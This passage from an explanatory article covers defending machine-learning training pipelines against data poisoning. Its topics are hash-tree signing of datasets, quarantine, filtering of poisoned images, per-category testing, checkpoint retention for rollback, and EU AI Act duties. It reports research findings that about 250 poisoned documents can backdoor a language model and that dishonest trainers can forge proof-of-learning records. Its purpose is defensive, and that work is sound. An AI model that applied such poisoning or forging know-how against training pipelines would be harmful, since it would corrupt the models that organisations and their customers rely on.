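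Signing a billion records one by one would be slow, so a company can combine their hashes into a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, and sign only the final hash, called the root. For eight payments, the software hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four new hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then the root, which changes if any payment changes.

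To prove that payment 3 belongs to the set, the processor supplies the hash of payment 4, the hash covering payments 1 and 2, and the hash covering payments 5 to 8. An auditor hashes payment 3, joins the result with the hash of payment 4, and continues up the tree. If the final hash equals the signed root, payment 3 was in the set. The auditor does not need to see any other payment.

Each extra level doubles the number of records that the tree can hold, so for N records the proof needs

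number of hashes = log₂ N, rounded up

A hash tree with 30 levels can hold 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion. A proof for one record in a tree of that size contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. For the nine million payments in the processor's 90-day window, a proof contains 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

Such a proof covers only one record. To check a whole training set, the job has to hash all of it, which takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing even a fairly small language model, with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Moving the hashing to the graphics chips that do the training, so that each piece of data is hashed as it loads, made checking datasets up to 180 times as fast.

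A rolling window changes every night, but the processor does not have to hash all 90 days again. In a hash tree, adding or changing one record affects only the hashes between that record and the root. Gan and Ghodsi also use a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of separate records, so that

hash(A and B together) − hash(A) = hash(B)

Each night the processor could add the hash of the new day's payments and subtract the hash of the oldest day's. But a lattice hash gives no short proof for a single record, so a company that wants both these updates and such proofs needs a second kind of hash as well.

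### What the check catches

The check catches changes to data after signing. If an intruder with a stolen storage key relabels some frauds as genuine, the root no longer matches, and the training job stops before the model trains on the false labels.

An intruder who also steals the curation job's signing key can give the false labels a valid signature. The ledger would show which key signed them and when, which helps the investigation but doesn't prevent the damage. The intruder could also restore last month's data along with its root, which has a genuine signature. To prevent this, the training job has to check the root's date as well as its signature.

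Signing does not detect data that was already false when it arrived. The processor would sign the fraud ring's purchases along with genuine payments, and a crawler's owner would sign a swapped picture from an expired domain. The agencies ask organisations to check for malicious or inaccurate material before storing data, but admit that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor".

The abort rule also gives an attacker a way to stop retraining. Someone who cannot forge a signature could still corrupt one payment every night, so the model would grow stale. If the processor has kept the intermediate hashes, it can follow the mismatch down the tree to the damaged payment in 24 steps and restore it from a backup. A full audit takes longer but could find other changes the intruder might have made.

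### Holding and cleaning new data

Because a signature cannot show that a record is true, new data needs other checks before it reaches the model. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data at all. But one of them, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommended filters at several points during collection in its earlier *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). It expected that people would need to review what the filters removed, which is possible only if the company keeps that data.

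The company can do this by holding new data in quarantine, a separate area that the training job cannot read, and releasing it after the checks. The processor could sign each payment record twice, once on arrival and once on release, so that the ledger also records who approved it. Holding the records for a week would do little harm to a fraud model, since most of the labels take longer than that to arrive. A week's delay would be much harder for Cursor, whose updates depend on data a few hours old.

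Later research has undermined the agencies' suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack a language model successfully, however much clean text surrounded them. Clarke and colleagues have since found cases in which clean data made an attack stronger.

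Removing the poison is a better aim, and some recent results are good. Han and colleagues developed a method that compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have already checked. By default the set has 22 images, of which 20 are clean and two poisoned. Each training image receives a score:

score = Σ exp(τ · sⱼ) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to checked image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how much more the closest matches count. An image's score is therefore a weighted share of poisoned images among the checked images it resembles, and the method discards any image that scores 0.5 or more.

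The test used 50,000 small images, 500 of them poisoned to make the model misread one chosen picture. The method found between 480 and all 500 of the poisoned images on average, depending on the attack. Clean images made up 35% to 51% of what it removed, but it never removed more than 2% of the training set in total. After cleaning, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

On a harder dataset with 200 categories, the method found only about half of the poisoned images, but still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It was weaker against backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%. A rival method reduced the success of three of the four backdoors much further, but left the model with an accuracy of only about 50%.

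Someone has to find two poisoned images before the method can start, so it is more useful for cleaning up known poisoning than for detecting it in the first place. An attacker who knew about the method could also try to make the poison resemble the clean examples. The checked set may contain mistakes too. Han and colleagues cite an older detector that relied on 100 supposedly clean images and did worse than guessing when one of them was poisoned.

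### Testing every model on the same cases

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on consistent test data and looking for declines in particular areas. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one and releasing it only if it reaches set performance targets.

Dahme's experiment shows why one overall score is not enough to check a retrained model. Dahme trained a small model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne, then changed the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car". The retrained model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 2.7 percentage points.

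The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck recordings in the training data, which makes the attack less surprising. Still, any model's overall score can hide failures on rare cases. If 100 of the processor's 100,000 daily payments are frauds, a model that labelled every payment legitimate would be 99.9% accurate. The processor therefore needs a separate score for each type of fraud.

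Separate scores would reveal changed labels but not a backdoor. A fixed test set also becomes stale. A model that has correctly adapted to new kinds of fraud may do worse on last year's cases, so the processor should also test on recent payments. It should sign the fixed set, because someone who can change the test set can hide a fault in the model.

### Linking data to models

The ledger describes the data, but after an attack the processor also needs to know which models used it. The lineage of each nightly model could include the root of its training snapshot, the code version, and the starting checkpoint. This takes a few hundred bytes per model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions a program, MLflow2PROV, that extracts lineage from tools many engineers already use. The program cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, and the same paper notes that many widely used datasets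 lack basic information about their sources and licences.

A lineage record can still be wrong. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that no efficient way yet exists to tie a finished model cryptographically to signed statements about its training data. An auditor could repeat parts of the training and compare the results with saved checkpoints, a method called proof-of-learning. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers have shown that a dishonest trainer can construct records that pass this test using less computation than honest training requires.

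### A poisoning attack discovered on day 40

Suppose the processor updates a warm-started model once a day. Poisoned payments start arriving on day 10, and investigators discover them on day 40, after that day's update. All 31 models from day 10 to day 40 are suspect. Deleting the poisoned payments now would not repair the latest model, because each model starts from the previous one's weights.

To repair the model, the processor goes back to the day 9 checkpoint and repeats the updates for days 10 to 40 without the poisoned data. It needs the lineage to establish when the poisoning began. If the ring had made its first purchases on day 3, the day 9 checkpoint would be poisoned too.

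Now suppose that the processor keeps checkpoints and table snapshots for seven days.

| What the repair needs | Age on day 40 | Available with seven-day retention? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from day 9 | 31 days | No |
| Snapshot behind the day 10 update | 30 days | No |
| Snapshot behind the day 33 update | 7 days | Yes, but it contains poison |

The oldest remaining checkpoint is from day 33, when the model had already been learning from the poison for more than three weeks, so the repair is impossible. If the payments are still in the current table, the processor can clean the table and train a new model from scratch. That is quick for a fraud model that trains in two hours, but for a model that takes weeks to train, losing the day 9 checkpoint would mean weeks of retraining.

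If each update trains on the latest 90 days of data, the processor has to keep older payments as well as the checkpoint. The update for day 10 also used payments from the 89 days before it, so by day 40 the processor would need 120 days of payments. In general, it has to keep data for the length of the window plus the time it takes to discover an attack.

The replay also takes time because the updates have to run in order, each starting from the weights of the last. At two hours each, 31 updates take 62 hours, and by then two or three more days of data are waiting. Meanwhile, the processor has to choose between a model that is a month out of date and one that an attacker has influenced. A rollback plan with earlier versions of both data and models, which AWS recommends, at least makes the older model available.

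The processor can recover without keeping every checkpoint. It could keep daily checkpoints for a week and weekly ones for a year, about 59 in total instead of 365. If the nearest clean checkpoint were from day 7, the processor would replay 33 updates instead of 31.

### Signed records and deletion requests

Suppose that on day 20 a customer asked the processor to delete a payment from day 5. The processor removed it from the table, but the day 9 checkpoint had already been trained on it. Returning to that checkpoint would restore the influence of a payment the processor had agreed to delete. The processor could instead go back to day 4 and replay 36 updates. But a large company constantly receives deletion requests for payments of every age, so it may have no old checkpoint that satisfies them all. Training from scratch on cleaned data is the only method that reliably removes the influence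 of both the poison and the deleted payments.

Deletion also conflicts with an append-only ledger. If the processor removes a payment, it can no longer recompute that payment's hash, and the check before training fails. It could delete the payment but keep the hash, so that the rest of the tree still works. But a payment has few details, and someone who knew most of them could guess the rest and check each guess against the hash. To prevent this, the processor can add a long random number to each payment before hashing it, then delete the number along with the payment. The ledger then shows that a record existed and the processor deleted it, but not what it contained.

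The agencies recommend an append-only database "where feasible", and concede that "there may be a need to delete older material that is no longer relevant". They do not set a retention period or explain how to reconcile such a database with a person's right to erasure. Their secure-deletion advice covers wiping whole drives, which would not help to remove one payment from a shared table.

NCSC's 2022 principles contain a more useful test: a company should ask how long after acting on a model's output it might have to explain or defend the decision, and whether logs, model weights or training data would be enough to do so. To explain why it blocked one payment, the processor might need only the model and that payment's details. To undo a poisoning attack, it also needs the training data, but only for as long as an attack is likely to stay hidden.

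### The EU's AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of this advice into law for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page will require developers to manage where their data came from and how they label, clean and update it. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people, especially where a model's outputs affect its later inputs, as when a fraud model blocks payments.

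Article 15 covers security. The original wording, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. The article mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. Neither article requires signatures, ledgers or a minimum period for keeping snapshots, so a company could meet the wording of both and still be unable to carry out the day 40 repair.

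These duties do not apply yet. An EU regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The list excludes the detection of financial fraud, so the processor's model would probably be exempt even after the duties take effect.

The rules cover systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is debatable whether nightly retraining counts as such a change. The NCSC would treat each retrained model as new, but a developer could argue that only the data had changed.

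It is also unclear what the duties will require in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

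NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, which gives engineers shared terms for the dangers. The six agencies recommend steps for dealing with those dangers. They cite the taxonomy's 2023 edition, although NIST had released a newer one in March 2025, two months before their guidance appeared.

### Signs of adoption

The evidence on how many organisations do any of this is indirect. Gan and Ghodsi wrote in October 2025 that existing machine learning systems did not verify the authenticity of their data or models. *SciCheck* reported in November 2026 that no existing tool for checking the integrity of machine learning produced a record that outsiders could audit independently. Both papers present new tools, so their authors have a reason to stress what others lack. But their accounts fit an earlier finding by Carlini and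 colleagues that three large image collections appeared without hashes even after a public warning. None of these researchers counted how many organisations sign their training data, or asked whether any began because of the agencies' advice.
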